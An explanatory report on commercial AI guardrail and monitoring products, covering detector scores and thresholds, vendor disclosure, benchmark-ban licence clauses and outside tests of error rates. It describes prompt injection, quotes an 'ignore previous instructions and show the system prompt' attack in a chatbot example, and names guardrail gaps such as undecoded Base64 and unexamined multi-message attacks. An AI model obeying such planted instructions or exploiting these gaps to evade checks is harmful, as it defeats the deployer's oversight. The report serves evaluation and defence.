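# Trade secrecy and auditability of commercial AI guardrail and monitoring products

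## What are AI guardrail and monitoring products, and what could their vendors be asked to disclose?

An AI guardrail is software outside an AI model that inspects the model's inputs, outputs or actions and blocks or flags some of them. A monitoring product records what an AI system does and raises alerts, usually without blocking anything. The term AI safety middleware covers both when a company (the vendor) sells them to sit between a model and its users or tools. The vendor's customer is the deployer, an organisation that runs an AI system in its own business, such as a bank with a chatbot for its account holders.

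Deployers buy guardrail and monitoring products because they cannot make the underlying model fully safe themselves. They then depend on software whose workings they mostly cannot see. The vendor holds the test results, reports of attacks that got past the product at other customers, and the detection model itself, and may regard any of these as a trade secret (roughly, information that has value because it is secret). It is hard to discuss whether a vendor should have to disclose some of this, and to whom, without knowing what a guardrail does with a message and what the vendor could disclose.

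### Where the product sits

The simplest arrangement checks both the user's prompt and the model's answer. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes a product that inspects the prompt, passes it (or a cleaned version) to the model, and then inspects the answer before the user sees it. *Guard API Endpoint*, from the security company Check Point, recommends screening every exchange after the model has answered, with an optional check on the prompt alone.

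An agent is an AI system that works through a task in steps and calls tools such as a search engine, a database or a payment service, so it needs more checkpoints. Microsoft offers four inspection points in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications: the user's input, the final output, the tool call (what the agent proposes to send to a tool) and the tool response (what comes back). The tool response matters because a web page or an email can contain instructions that an attacker has planted for the agent to obey, which is called prompt injection.

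A guardrail can only catch content at the checkpoints where someone has turned it on. In an example from Microsoft, a guardrail scans an agent's input and output for violent content, but not what the agent sends to its tools or receives from them. A product's design can also leave gaps. Google's Model Armor checks each prompt and response separately and keeps no conversation history, so it doesn't examine an attack spread over several messages as a whole.

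Monitoring products mainly observe an AI system rather than intervene in it. Microsoft's Foundry Control Plane, for example, traces an agent's run from end to end, including its reasoning steps, tool calls and cost, and lets the deployer set thresholds that trigger alerts. In practice guardrails and monitoring products overlap, because many guardrails have a monitor-only mode. The testing firm NSS Labs groups both under the label "AI Protection Systems" and defines them by their position outside the model.

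### One request, from detector to log entry

Check Point's documentation gives the example of a shop with a chatbot that answers questions, takes orders and gives refunds. A user tells the chatbot to ignore its previous instructions and show its system prompt, the deployer's hidden instructions to the model. The model complies. Before the answer goes out, the shop's application sends the whole exchange to Check Point's server.

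There, a set of detectors screens the exchange. Each detector checks for one type of problem, such as prompt attacks, leaked personal data or suspicious links, and uses a number or level to rate how likely the exchange is to be harmful. The scale in Check Point's *Guard Results API Endpoint* runs from L1, "Confident", to L5, "Unlikely".

The product then compares the score with a threshold, the level at which it flags an exchange. The deployer chooses the threshold in advance from the four levels in Check Point's *Policies*, which run from L1 (lenient) to L4 (paranoid, the default). If the prompt-attack detector rates the chatbot exchange L2, "Very likely", the product will flag it if the deployer chose L2 or stricter, but not if the deployer chose L1.

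The shop's application receives a "flagged" field, set to true or false, and an identifying number for the request. The application then determines whether to block the answer, warn the user, alert the security team, or only keep the record. To learn which detectors fired, and at what confidence level, the deployer has to ask for a breakdown in its request. In Detect mode, which is meant for trial periods, the "flagged" field is always false, even when a detector has found something.

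The last step is the log entry, which often depends on the deployer. Model Armor, for example, keeps no content unless the customer turns on Google's logging service. An auditor who arrives months after an incident can examine only the records that were kept.

Other vendors separate the score from the decision at a different point. The API described in *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, returns a score between 0 and 1 for each check and blocks nothing. The deployer writes the threshold and the action into its own code. Microsoft's content filters rate severity, which differs from confidence because a detector can be quite sure that a message is a mild insult.

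Vendors also use the same setting names to mean different things. In AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, "High" is the strictest setting and blocks even content that the detector flags with low confidence. Google's "High" setting flags only near-certain violations. Microsoft's flags only the most severe content, although Microsoft labels it "Most restrictive" in the same table. An auditor therefore needs to know which product a deployer uses to interpret a report that its guardrail is set to "High".

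### Who sells them and who relies on them

Three kinds of companies sell guardrails. Cloud providers (Amazon, Microsoft, Google) offer them alongside the models they host. Established security companies add them to their firewalls and other products. Specialist start-ups built many of the early ones. As of 20 November 2026, Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails* listed 17 tools, five of them open source or with an open-source edition. It marked six of the 17 as acquired or owned by a larger company.

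Security companies have been buying most of the best-known specialists. In September 2025, Check Point agreed to buy Lakera, whose product became the guardrail in the chatbot example. *Check Point acquires Lakera for $300 million to bolster AI security features* (Ynetnews) placed that deal in a wave of acquisitions that included SentinelOne's purchase of Prompt Security and Cato Networks' purchase of Aim. CrowdStrike has since moved to acquire Fiddler AI and Dreadnode, according to *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (Deutscher, November 2026).

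Buyers have acquired only part of the market, though. The security executive Lenny Zeltser helps maintain a catalogue of 239 products that defend AI systems, and so far only a little more than one in ten of them have been acquired. Almost half of the 239 protect the data that flows through a running AI system, the category that includes guardrails. Independent firms can still raise large sums, as Arghire (2026) reported in September in *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*.

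AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes several uses for guardrails, including a chatbot that filters toxic replies, a banking application that blocks illegal investment advice, and a call centre that strips personal details from conversation summaries. Engineers like guardrails because they can add one without retraining the model and reuse it across many applications. *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, by Burt, Maietta and Posniewski, argues that organisations often end up treating the guardrail as their main safety mechanism when it should be a backup. They want governance teams to ask which risks the guardrail leaves uncovered and what evidence exists that it works reliably. All three work at Luminos.AI and have a commercial interest in what comes after guardrails, but these are fair questions for any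 buyer to ask.

The product also affects people other than the deployer, who never chose it. The bank's customers rely on it to stop bad advice, and they go without an answer when it blocks a legitimate question.

### Four kinds of information, four audiences

A demand that vendors "disclose how the product performs" can refer to at least four things.

The score for each decision is the smallest of these disclosures, a single number or level for one message. Some deployers already receive it, as the AWS and Check Point examples show.

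The deployer and the vendor each control part of a product's thresholds and settings. The deployer chooses a level, such as L2, but the vendor sets the confidence a detector must reach before a result counts as L2. Check Point describes that level as "Balanced, some false positives". A deployer can know its own setting without knowing how many errors it produces.

Failure data means measured error rates, records of missed or wrongly flagged items, known weaknesses and incident reports. Google discloses, for example, that Model Armor does not decode Base64, a common way of encoding data as text. Deployers can use that information to decode messages before screening them, but attackers can also use it to evade screening. Deployers can gather some failure data themselves, but they are more likely to hear about false alarms, because blocked users complain, than to notice missed attacks, which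 look like ordinary traffic in the logs.

The internals are the detection model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its training data and any hand-written rules. Vendors have the clearest commercial stake in these. Citi Ventures, an investor in Lakera, wrote in *Congratulating Lakera on its recent acquisition* that proprietary training data had set the company apart from its competitors. Some of that data comes from Gandalf, a public game in which players try to trick a chatbot, and Check Point (2025) put the collection at more than 80 million adversarial patterns. Such secrecy is not universal, since Meta's Llama Guard, a family of guardrail models, is open.

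A disclosure request depends as much on who would receive the information as on the information itself. A deployer wants to choose and tune a product. An auditor is an outside examiner who wants to check someone else's claim and report a conclusion. A regulator may have the legal power to demand documents and a duty to keep them confidential. The public includes researchers and people whose messages get blocked, but also the vendor's competitors and attackers. The table shows what "disclose" would plausibly mean for each pairing of audience and information.

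| | Deployer | Auditor | Regulator | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Score for each decision** | A field in the live response, which the deployer can store | A sample of logged decisions to compare with human judgments | Records of particular decisions after a complaint or incident | An explanation to the person whose message the product blocked |
| **Thresholds and settings** | The available levels, with the error rates to expect at each | The settings in force on given dates, with a history of changes | The settings at the time of an incident | A published setting, which attackers can read too |
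| **Failure data** | Error rates on traffic like its own, and prompt notice of new weaknesses | The test items and labels behind the vendor's figures, or permission to run new tests | Incident reports and error rates, in confidence | Published error rates with the test method |
| **Internals** | A description of what the detectors cover | Supervised inspection, with no copies to take away | Production of documents or code under legal order | Open release of weights, data or rules |

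The cells differ greatly in how much the disclosure would harm the vendor. "Disclose the failure data" could mean posting a list of attacks that currently work, which attackers could use, or showing that list to an auditor who publishes only a failure rate. Someone can reasonably oppose the first and support the second.

### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Buyers often receive failure data as a single percentage, which can be of little use. For example, suppose a deployer's system receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 500 are hostile and 99,500 are harmless. The base rate, or the share of requests that are hostile, is 0.5%.

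The deployer can run its guardrail at either of two settings. Setting A catches 90% of hostile requests, so its false negative rate (the share of harmful items it misses) is 10%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless items it wrongly flags, is 2%. Setting B catches only 70% but has a false positive rate of 0.2%. Accuracy is the share of all requests that the product sorts correctly.

| Per day | Setting A | Setting B | Product that flags nothing |
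|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile requests caught | 450 | 350 | 0 |
| Hostile requests missed | 50 | 150 | 500 |
| False alarms | 1,990 | 199 | 0 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 18% | 64% | no alarms |
| Accuracy | 97.96% | 99.65% | 99.5% |

With Setting A, the product handles 97,960 of the 100,000 requests correctly, counting 450 hostile requests it catches and 97,510 harmless ones it leaves alone. With Setting B, the total is 99,651, from 350 hostile requests and 99,301 harmless ones. A product that does nothing gets all 99,500 harmless requests right, so it scores higher than Setting A.

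The reason is visible in the formula. If b is the base rate,

accuracy = b × (share of hostile items caught) + (1 − b) × (1 − false positive rate).

With b at 0.005, a product that catches every attack is only half a percentage point more accurate than one that catches none, if both treat harmless traffic the same way. Accuracy therefore depends almost entirely on how the product treats harmless traffic.

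Accuracy also doesn't settle which setting is better, because it counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which hardly any deployer would. Moving from B to A catches 100 more hostile requests a day and adds 1,791 false alarms, about 18 for each extra catch. That is a bad trade if a missed request leads to a rude reply, but it may be acceptable if a miss means that an agent sends a customer's money to a stranger.

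The base rate can even reverse which setting scores higher on accuracy. On a test set with equal numbers of hostile and harmless items, the same product will score 94% at Setting A and 84.9% at Setting B. A vendor could truthfully quote whichever figure it liked. It could also quote the 90% catch rate from Setting A next to the 0.2% false positive rate from Setting B, if nobody asked whether both came from the same threshold. A buyer can therefore learn almost nothing from a headline accuracy figure without the threshold, the base rate and both error rates.

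Real claims are sometimes better than that but still incomplete. When Check Point announced the Lakera deal, it claimed a detection rate above 98% and a false positive rate below 0.5%. At exactly those rates, the deployer in the example would catch 490 attacks, miss 10 and get about 498 false alarms, so around half its alarms would be real. A product that did this would be very good, but the announcement gave neither the sensitivity level nor the test data, so readers cannot tell whose traffic produced the rates. The level matters because Check Point itself describes L1 as having very few false positives and L4 as having more false positives but very few misses.

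Vendors reasonably reply that no single number would be right for everyone. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* for its content filters states that "there's no universally applicable estimate of accuracy", because performance depends on the customer's use and data. Check Point adds that customers at production scale typically see fewer than 0.5% false positives after calibration, and that a small or untuned trial is not representative. Performance does vary, since harmless traffic full of computer code or encoded images will set off more false alarms than small talk will. This variation is a reason not to rely on one published rate, and a fairly strong reason to give deployers the scores and test access they need to measure their own.

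Measuring error rates takes more data than a buyer might expect. Lakera advises customers to measure both true and false positive rates on representative data, and Microsoft suggests starting with 50 items per category. With 50 harmless messages, Setting B would produce no false alarms about nine times in ten, and Setting A would produce none more than a third of the time, so the deployer could easily miss the difference between them. With 500, the deployer should expect about ten false alarms from A and one from B.

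## What do vendors disclose now, and what do their contracts forbid customers to publish?

Guardrail vendors tell deployers a fair amount about each decision and much less about how often those decisions are wrong. Deployers can learn some of what is missing by running their own tests, but some vendors' contracts forbid them to publish the results.

Current products differ mostly in how much detail they return with each decision. Check Point AI Guardrails (formerly Lakera Guard), Amazon Bedrock Guardrails and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety are closed commercial services. OpenAI Guardrails is a software library that uses a language model to judge each conversation. OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* documents its detector for jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. *Prompt Guard 2* documents a small open-weight classifier from Meta that anyone can download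 and run.

| Product | What comes back for each decision | Who sets the threshold | Error rates available to a buyer | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Check Point AI Guardrails** | A yes/no flag and, on request, a level from L1 to L5 for each detector | The deployer picks one of four levels, which the vendor defines | A target of about 0.1% false positives on the customer's own data | No |
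| **Amazon Bedrock Guardrails** | Standard filters: an action and a confidence of none, low, medium or high. Newer checks: one of six numbers from 0 to 1 | The deployer | Two summary figures from AWS's own tests | No |
| **Azure AI Content Safety** | A severity level for each type of harm | The deployer | No general figure, because Microsoft holds that accuracy depends on the customer's use | No |
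| **OpenAI Guardrails (jailbreak detector)** | A yes/no flag, a confidence from 0 to 1, the threshold in force and a written reason | The deployer | Several measures for each of four models, with a description of the test data | No, the models that do the judging are closed |
| **Prompt Guard 2** | A label (benign or malicious) and the probability of "malicious" | The deployer, in its own code | Whatever anyone cares to measure | Yes |

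### Lakera's move from decimals to levels

Lakera's product has reported its scores in at least two ways. An earlier version very probably returned decimals, though the evidence is second-hand. LiteLLM's *Lakera AI*, the documentation of a gateway that connects applications to many models, includes a sample response from an August 2024 build of Lakera's software, with scores of 0.999 for prompt injection and 0.0 for jailbreaks. The model in the sample is called "lakera-guard-1". Lakera's *Legacy prompt injection detection* uses the same name for an endpoint (an address to which software sends requests) that Lakera has since retired and replaced, but the page doesn't show what the results looked like.

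The current product sets the threshold using the four levels from the chatbot example, L1 to L4. Check Point describes the third as "Stricter, expect false positives but very low false negatives". It models the scale on the "paranoia levels" that OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, defined for web application firewalls. Levels are easier to explain than decimals, but they give the deployer less control, because it can't choose a threshold between L2 and L3 the way it could choose one between 0.90 and 0.95.

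For a while, deployers could see these levels only through a separate results endpoint. Check Point intends the endpoint for calibration, in which a deployer runs old traffic through it, looks at the level each detector gives, and picks a setting. The endpoint makes no flagging decision. Check Point advises against using it in live applications, because the product doesn't log those requests as screening requests and the deployer can no longer control its defences through a policy.

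In June 2026 Lakera added the same levels to the ordinary response, as described in its *Enhanced Breakdown Response*. The optional breakdown had previously shown only whether each detector had fired, and Lakera's API reference, *Screen content for threats*, still describes it that way. The levels matter most after an attack gets through. If the policy was set to L2 and the log shows that the detector rated the attack L3, the deployer knows that a stricter setting would have caught it. A rating of L5 means that no available setting would have caught it.

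### Why a level doesn't reveal an error rate

Check Point defines its levels, such as "Very likely", as indicating the probability that the content contains a threat, but it attaches no numbers to them, so a deployer who sees a rating doesn't know how often it is right. No single number would hold for every customer, because the probability depends on what share of a customer's content contains threats.

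For example, suppose a detector gives the rating L2 to 60% of attacks and to 0.5% of harmless messages. If b is the share of messages that are attacks, then the chance that an L2 message really is an attack is

(b × 0.6) / (b × 0.6 + (1 − b) × 0.005).

On a test set made up half of attacks, 99% of the messages the detector flags are attacks. On live traffic where 0.5% of messages are attacks, the figure for the same detector is 38%.

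A vendor could still help a lot by publishing the 60% and the 0.5%, along with a description of the messages it tested. A deployer could then put its own base rate into the formula. The result would be rough, since harmless traffic also differs between customers, but much more useful than an adjective such as "accurate".

Check Point offers a tool, the Policy Impact Simulator, that shows what share of a customer's past traffic each setting would flag. This is useful for predicting how many users a setting will annoy or how many alerts the security team will have to read. It doesn't separate correct flags from false ones:

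share flagged = b × (share of attacks caught) + (1 − b) × (false positive rate).

The deployer knows the left side but none of the three quantities on the right. If the simulator shows 2,440 flags in 100,000 requests, the product may have caught 450 of 500 attacks and raised 1,990 false alarms, or it may have caught 1,900 of 2,000 attacks and raised 540. To find out which, someone has to read a sample of the messages, including some the product let through, and label them by hand.

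Numeric scores don't solve the problem either. AWS's *Safeguard your agentic AI applications with the Amazon Bedrock Guardrails InvokeGuardrailChecks API* (2026) promotes the company's new scores as a replacement for "opaque pass-or-fail outcomes". The scores take only six values: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. For harmful content and prompt attacks, they measure the severity of the content, "not the certainty of the underlying model". AWS's sample code blocks anything at 0.8 or above and sends anything from 0.4 up to 0.8 to a human reviewer. AWS suggests that a financial application might block at 0.4 and a creative writing tool only at 0.8, but gives no error rate for either threshold. A deployer with labelled data could calculate the error rate at each threshold, which it couldn't do from a yes-or-no result.

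A buyer who switches products can also misread the new scores. Pangea, another guardrail vendor, returns a confidence score from 0.00 to 1.00 that applies to the result "whether positive or negative", so 0.95 can mean that the detector is confident a message is harmless. If the buyer kept a rule from another product and blocked everything above 0.9, it would block some messages that the detector had confidently judged harmless.

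### The error rates vendors do publish

According to Lakera's evaluation guide, a successful trial typically ends with a false positive rate of about 0.1% on the customer's own production data, well under the 0.5% ceiling that Check Point has quoted elsewhere. The guide recommends measuring how many attacks the product catches, but its description of success includes no figure for missed attacks, so a product that flagged nothing would meet the 0.1% target.

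AWS gives figures for both sides, in compressed form. When it released a new version of its content filters, it reported in AWS's *Tailor responsible AI with new safeguard tiers in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) that its own tests showed recall above 78% and balanced accuracy above 88% across the 14 most common languages. Recall is the share of harmful items caught. Balanced accuracy is the average of that share and the share of harmless items correctly left alone:

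balanced accuracy = (recall + 1 − false positive rate) / 2.

If both figures were just above their stated minimums, the false positive rate would be about 2%. With 500 harmful requests in 100,000, the filter would catch 390, miss 110 and raise 1,990 false alarms. The real rates could be better, since AWS gives only lower bounds. Buyers have to calculate these estimates themselves, and AWS doesn't identify the test data next to the figures.

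AWS's marketing is less precise. On its product page, AWS advertises that Bedrock Guardrails can block "up to 88%" of harmful content in text and images, but a post on its news blog has "up to 88% accuracy". Accuracy is a different measure because it also counts harmless content correctly allowed through. If both figures described the same test, the false positive rate would have to be 12%, whatever the mix of harmful and harmless items. Someone at AWS probably used the two terms interchangeably. "Up to" also gives buyers only the maximum performance, when they need to know the minimum.

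OpenAI's documentation is far more informative and includes some unflattering results. OpenAI collected 18,673 jailbreak attempts from three public collections and 12,433 harmless conversations, then tested each model on a random sample of 4,000, half of each kind. At a false positive rate of 1%, the jailbreak detector caught every attack with gpt-4.1 as the judge but none with gpt-4.1-mini, the default.

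The other figures help explain that zero. When the default model catches 90% of attacks, 96.8% of its flags are correct, which implies a false positive rate of about 3% on a sample split evenly between attacks and harmless conversations. The model probably gives its top score to around 3% of harmless conversations, so no threshold can lower the rate to 1% without stopping the detector from flagging anything. In the traffic from the earlier example, a 3% rate would mean nearly 3,000 false alarms a day against 450 attacks caught. A deployer that learns this before buying can choose the larger model and accept that a typical check will take about three seconds instead of one and a half.

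OpenAI recommends starting with a threshold of 0.7 but doesn't report the error rates at that threshold. It also used gpt-4.1 to write the harmless conversations in its test, which may have made them unusually easy for gpt-4.1 to recognise. Readers can spot this possible flaw only because OpenAI described how it built the test.

### Benchmark clauses

Deployers can test products themselves, and sharing the results would save others a lot of work. A benchmark clause is a contract term that forbids or limits testing a product or publishing the results. The best-known kind is the DeWitt clause, named after David DeWitt, a database researcher at the University of Wisconsin. In 1983 he and two colleagues published a comparison of database systems in which Oracle's product did badly. Oracle then changed its licence to forbid customers from publishing benchmark results, and other database companies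 copied the term.

The practice has spread unevenly to security software. Palo Alto Networks' *End User License Agreement* (2025) covers all of the company's products, including Prisma AIRS, its platform for securing AI. CrowdStrike also applies one set of terms to everything it sells. AWS (2026) addresses benchmarks in its general service terms, which cover Bedrock Guardrails. Guardrails AI, a specialist vendor, has its own *Terms of Use* (2025).

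| Vendor | Testing for the customer's own use | Publishing the results | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Palo Alto Networks** | No ban in the benchmark clause | Forbidden | Applies to tests by the customer's contractors too |
| **CrowdStrike** | Comparison with other products allowed | Forbidden | No stress tests or "competitive benchmarking" |
| **AWS** | Allowed | Allowed | The tester must share everything needed to repeat the test, and AWS may test the tester's products |
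| **Guardrails AI** | No ban in the list of restrictions | No explicit ban in the list of restrictions | Customers may not disclose "any data contained in the Platform" to outsiders |

Palo Alto Networks' February 2025 licence says customers may not "disclose, publish or otherwise make publicly available" any benchmark, performance or comparison test. The company's *End User Agreement* (2022) contains the same words. In November 2026 the 2022 agreement was still the newest superseded licence in the company's *Legal Document Archive*, which implies that the February 2025 version remains in force. It isn't clear whether "disclose" covers a private report to an auditor or another company. The whole phrase may concern only public release, but a cautious lawyer would probably tell the customer to ask first.

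A customer that breaks the benchmark ban could be liable for large damages. The licence generally caps each side's liability for direct damages at $1 million or the amount the customer paid, whichever is greater, but the cap doesn't apply to breaches of the use restrictions, which include the benchmark ban. Palo Alto Networks can also terminate the agreement if the customer doesn't fix a material breach within 30 days.

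The ban doesn't stop the vendor from publicising favourable test results. Palo Alto Networks has promoted a 99% result for one of its other security products from the testing lab AV-Comparatives. It has also published findings from the testing firm Miercom in which firewalls from a named rival, Fortinet, performed poorly. Neither test concerned a guardrail, but under the ban the vendor can promote good results to buyers while customers must keep bad ones private.

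AWS's clause, by contrast, requires anyone who runs a benchmark to give AWS "all information necessary to replicate" it, and to include the same information in anything published. The tester also agrees that AWS may benchmark the tester's own products and publish the results, even if the terms of those products forbid it. A rival vendor that agrees to this can't enforce its own benchmark ban against AWS, while a bank gives up nothing because it sells no software for AWS to test.

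Fiddler, which sells guardrails, compared its product with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails and Azure AI Content Safety on public datasets and published the report. Vendors have an incentive to design tests they will win, so buyers should be suspicious of the ranking, but others can at least check it because the data is public. If CrowdStrike completes its purchase of Fiddler and puts the product under its standard terms, competitors will no longer be free to test that product and publish a similar comparison.

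The AWS form creates a problem for serious testers, however. The best protection against a vendor tuning its product to the test is a held-out test set, which the vendor never sees. A tester that must hand over everything needed to replicate the result will probably have to hand over that set, and can then use it only once. Deployers have a similar problem when their test data consists of real customers' messages. AWS is also much stricter about features still in preview, treating customers' observations of how these features perform as its own confidential information. Nobody can therefore publish a warning about a new detector until AWS makes it generally available.

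### Reasons for the clauses, and limits on them

The best argument for benchmark clauses is that it's easy to run a bad test. Lakera's evaluation guide lists several common mistakes. A tester who pastes the system prompt into the user's message will make harmless requests look like injections. One who leaves the policy at its default measures the strictest setting. Some public datasets contain wrong labels. A prompt-attack detector also hasn't failed if it ignores a request for bomb-making instructions, because that request isn't a prompt attack. A vendor could unfairly lose sales over a published test with any of these faults, and corrections rarely reach as many people as the original claim. Vendors can also argue that frequent detector updates make results outdated, and that a detailed report may contain attacks that still work.

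These reasons justify conditions on publishing, but not a complete ban. Requiring testers to share their methods, as AWS does, lets a vendor show publicly that a test is faulty. A short delay before publication would give the vendor time to fix any flaw the test found. A ban suppresses careful tests along with careless ones, and buyers can't tell how many of either exist.

The law does little to restrict these clauses when both sides are businesses. In the best-known American case, New York's attorney general sued Network Associates, which then made McAfee antivirus software, for telling customers that they needed its consent to publish reviews or benchmark results. In 2003 a state court ordered the company to stop using that language. The court objected mainly to the deceptive wording, which could lead customers to think that the law itself imposed the ban. A plainly worded contract term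 might well survive the same challenge.

The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids standard contract terms that stop individuals from reviewing or assessing a product they have bought. The Act is of little use to a bank that buys a guardrail, because a bank is not an individual.

The EU's 2009 Software Directive lets a lawful user of a program observe, study and test how it works during normal use to learn the ideas behind it, and voids contract terms that take this right away. The directive doesn't mention publishing the results. The right belongs to people who have a right to use a copy of the program, so it applies awkwardly to a hosted guardrail, where the customer sends messages to the vendor's server and never receives a copy.

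A benchmark clause binds only those who have agreed to it, so an independent researcher with no contract is free to publish. But researchers usually get access to a hosted guardrail by opening an account and accepting the terms.

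## What have outside tests of commercial guardrails found?

Outside testers have measured the error rates of several commercial guardrails, and the results vary too much for a single figure to describe any one product. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety has caught between 0% and 84% of harmful items, depending on who tested it and how. All the testers used black-box tests, in which they sent text to a product and recorded its response without seeing its internals.

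### Error rates depend on the subject matter

In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) covered the widest range of subjects. They collected more than 150 safety policies from regulators, companies and professional bodies in eight domains, including finance, law and social media. They extracted over 1,000 rules from these policies, then had language models write more than 100,000 test items. Some items break a rule, and others are safe but on the same topic. They tested 19 guardrails at their default settings, including Amazon Bedrock Guardrails and Azure AI Content Safety.

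Bedrock caught 80% of the harmful items about cybersecurity, 53% of those about finance and 27% of those based on the EU's AI Act. Azure caught none of the finance items and at most 13% in any domain. The table gives both error rates for social media, where the false positive rates are averages for each platform.

| Type of platform | Bedrock: harmful items missed | Bedrock: safe items flagged | Azure: harmful items missed | Azure: safe items flagged |
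|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Messaging (Instagram, X)** | 72% | 8–9% | 87% | 2–3% |
| **Communities (Reddit, Discord)** | 50% | 13–23% | 89% | 1–3% |
| **Streaming (YouTube, Spotify)** | 66% | 9% | 87% | 1–3% |

These figures look worse than what most deployers would see. Azure's text filter covers hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, so Microsoft didn't build it to detect requests for help with insider trading. A bank can take the 0% as a sign that it needs another product for that risk. The safe items are also unusually hard to classify, because many are harmful requests changed just enough to make them harmless. WildGuard, an open model, caught 85–88% of the harmful social media items but wrongly flagged 38–49% of the safe ones.

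Two of the researchers are affiliated with Virtue AI, which sells guardrails and helped fund the work. Its product isn't among the 19.

Error rates also vary within a single type of harm. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five commercial services that rate text for hate speech. Companies use these services mainly on comments and posts, though OpenAI's also screens ChatGPT conversations. The table compares two of the four datasets. Civil Comments consists of long comments with explicit hate speech, while SBIC consists of posts that mostly imply it.

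| Service | Civil Comments: harmless flagged | Civil Comments: hateful missed | SBIC: harmless flagged | SBIC: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Amazon Comprehend** | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| **Google Natural Language** | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| **Azure Content Moderator** | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| **OpenAI Moderation** | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| **Perspective (Jigsaw, part of Google)** | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

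Every service missed far more hate speech when the writer avoided explicit words. Averages also hid severe problems with particular groups. Google's service labelled 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people as toxic, although half of the 400 were harmless. When the researchers changed only the word that names a group, the services generally gave higher hate scores to sentences that mentioned a minority, most consistently gay people.

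Hartmann and colleagues could not confirm the cause of this pattern because the vendors keep their training data secret, but they suspect that most training examples containing words such as "gay" were hateful. They also found that Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI did not document their model versions and updates well enough for a customer to follow changes, so a reader can't tell whether a vendor has since fixed the problem. The team repeated its main experiments about three months later and got consistent results, which makes a temporary fault unlikely.

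### How much the threshold matters

At a strict threshold, each extra attack caught can come with a very large number of false alarms. *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* (2025), by Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, Unit 42, compared the guardrails built into three large cloud platforms. The team used the same language model on each platform, switched on every safety filter and chose the strictest setting. It then sent 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreak prompts that had worked on models in earlier research. The last two columns apply the results for the input filters to the earlier example of 100,000 requests a day, 500 of them hostile.

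| | Jailbreaks blocked | Harmless prompts blocked | Attacks caught per day | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Platform 1** | 65 of 123 | 0.1% | 264 | about 100 |
| **Platform 2** | 112 of 123 | 0.6% | 455 | about 600 |
| **Platform 3** | 114 of 123 | 13.1% | 463 | about 13,000 |

Each day, Platform 3 would catch about eight more attacks than Platform 2 and raise over 12,000 more false alarms. The estimate of eight is doubtful because it is based on a difference of two prompts in 123, which could easily be chance. Of the 131 harmless prompts that Platform 3 blocked, 95 were maths questions, so a deployer whose users never ask about maths would probably see a much lower false-alarm rate.

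The output filters blocked at most two harmful responses on any platform. This is weak evidence of how well the filters work, because the model had often already refused the request, leaving no harmful response to block.

Unit 42 did not name the platforms, and gave impartiality as the reason. Buyers therefore can't use the results to choose a product, and nobody else can rerun the test on the same platforms to check it. Palo Alto Networks sells its own AI security products, so it gains if readers conclude that built-in guardrails are unreliable, whichever platforms they are. (Its licence forbids customers to publish comparable tests of those products.)

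Each vendor decides what its strictest setting means, and Unit 42 could not see the thresholds behind it. Platform 3's strictest setting may be much stricter than Platform 1's. If so, the table compares how cautiously the vendors designed their settings, and Platform 3 might do as well as Platform 2 at its next-strictest setting. Unit 42 finished the work before 10 March 2025. It tested only the strictest settings, so a deployer can't use the results to predict how the defaults will perform.

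When a service returns scores, a tester can tell whether its errors come from a poor detector or a badly placed threshold. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful item a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A detector that guesses has an AUC of 50%, and the choice of threshold doesn't affect the AUC. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-written set of implied hate speech, Hartmann and colleagues measured an AUC of 83% for Perspective but an accuracy of only 62%. The service missed 75% of the hateful items and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones. Perspective ranked the items fairly well, but the threshold was too high, and a deployer could catch many more hateful items by lowering it.

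Kang and colleagues couldn't do the same for Bedrock and Azure, which they say expose no explicit scores. Both products do return coarse levels, so the team could have measured error rates at several settings, though in less detail than a continuous score allows. Bedrock's 27% on the AI Act items could reflect a weak detector or a default threshold that is too lenient. A deployer would need to know which, because only the threshold is easy to change.

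### Why vendors tend to win their own tests

Beijing Caizhi Tech sells DKnownAI Guard, a guardrail for AI agents. In *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, company staff Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared it with products from AWS, Microsoft and Lakera. DKnownAI Guard had the lowest rate for both types of error.

| Product | Harmful items missed, of 852 | Harmless items flagged, of 166 |
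|---|---|---|
| **DKnownAI Guard** | 30 (3.5%) | 16 (9.6%) |
| **Lakera Guard** | 40 (4.7%) | 21 (12.7%) |
| **Amazon Bedrock Guardrails** | 109 (12.8%) | 17 (10.2%) |
| **Azure AI Content Safety** | 137 (16.1%) | 24 (14.5%) |

The choice of data favours the company. Li and colleagues drew 1,018 items from eight public collections that had labelled all of them harmful, then relabelled them by hand and judged that 166 posed no real threat. Those 166 make up the entire harmless sample, so the second column mostly measures how often each product disagrees with Caizhi's staff about borderline cases. People who build a detector will tend to agree with colleagues who label its test data about what counts as harmful. The lead over Amazon on false positives is one item.

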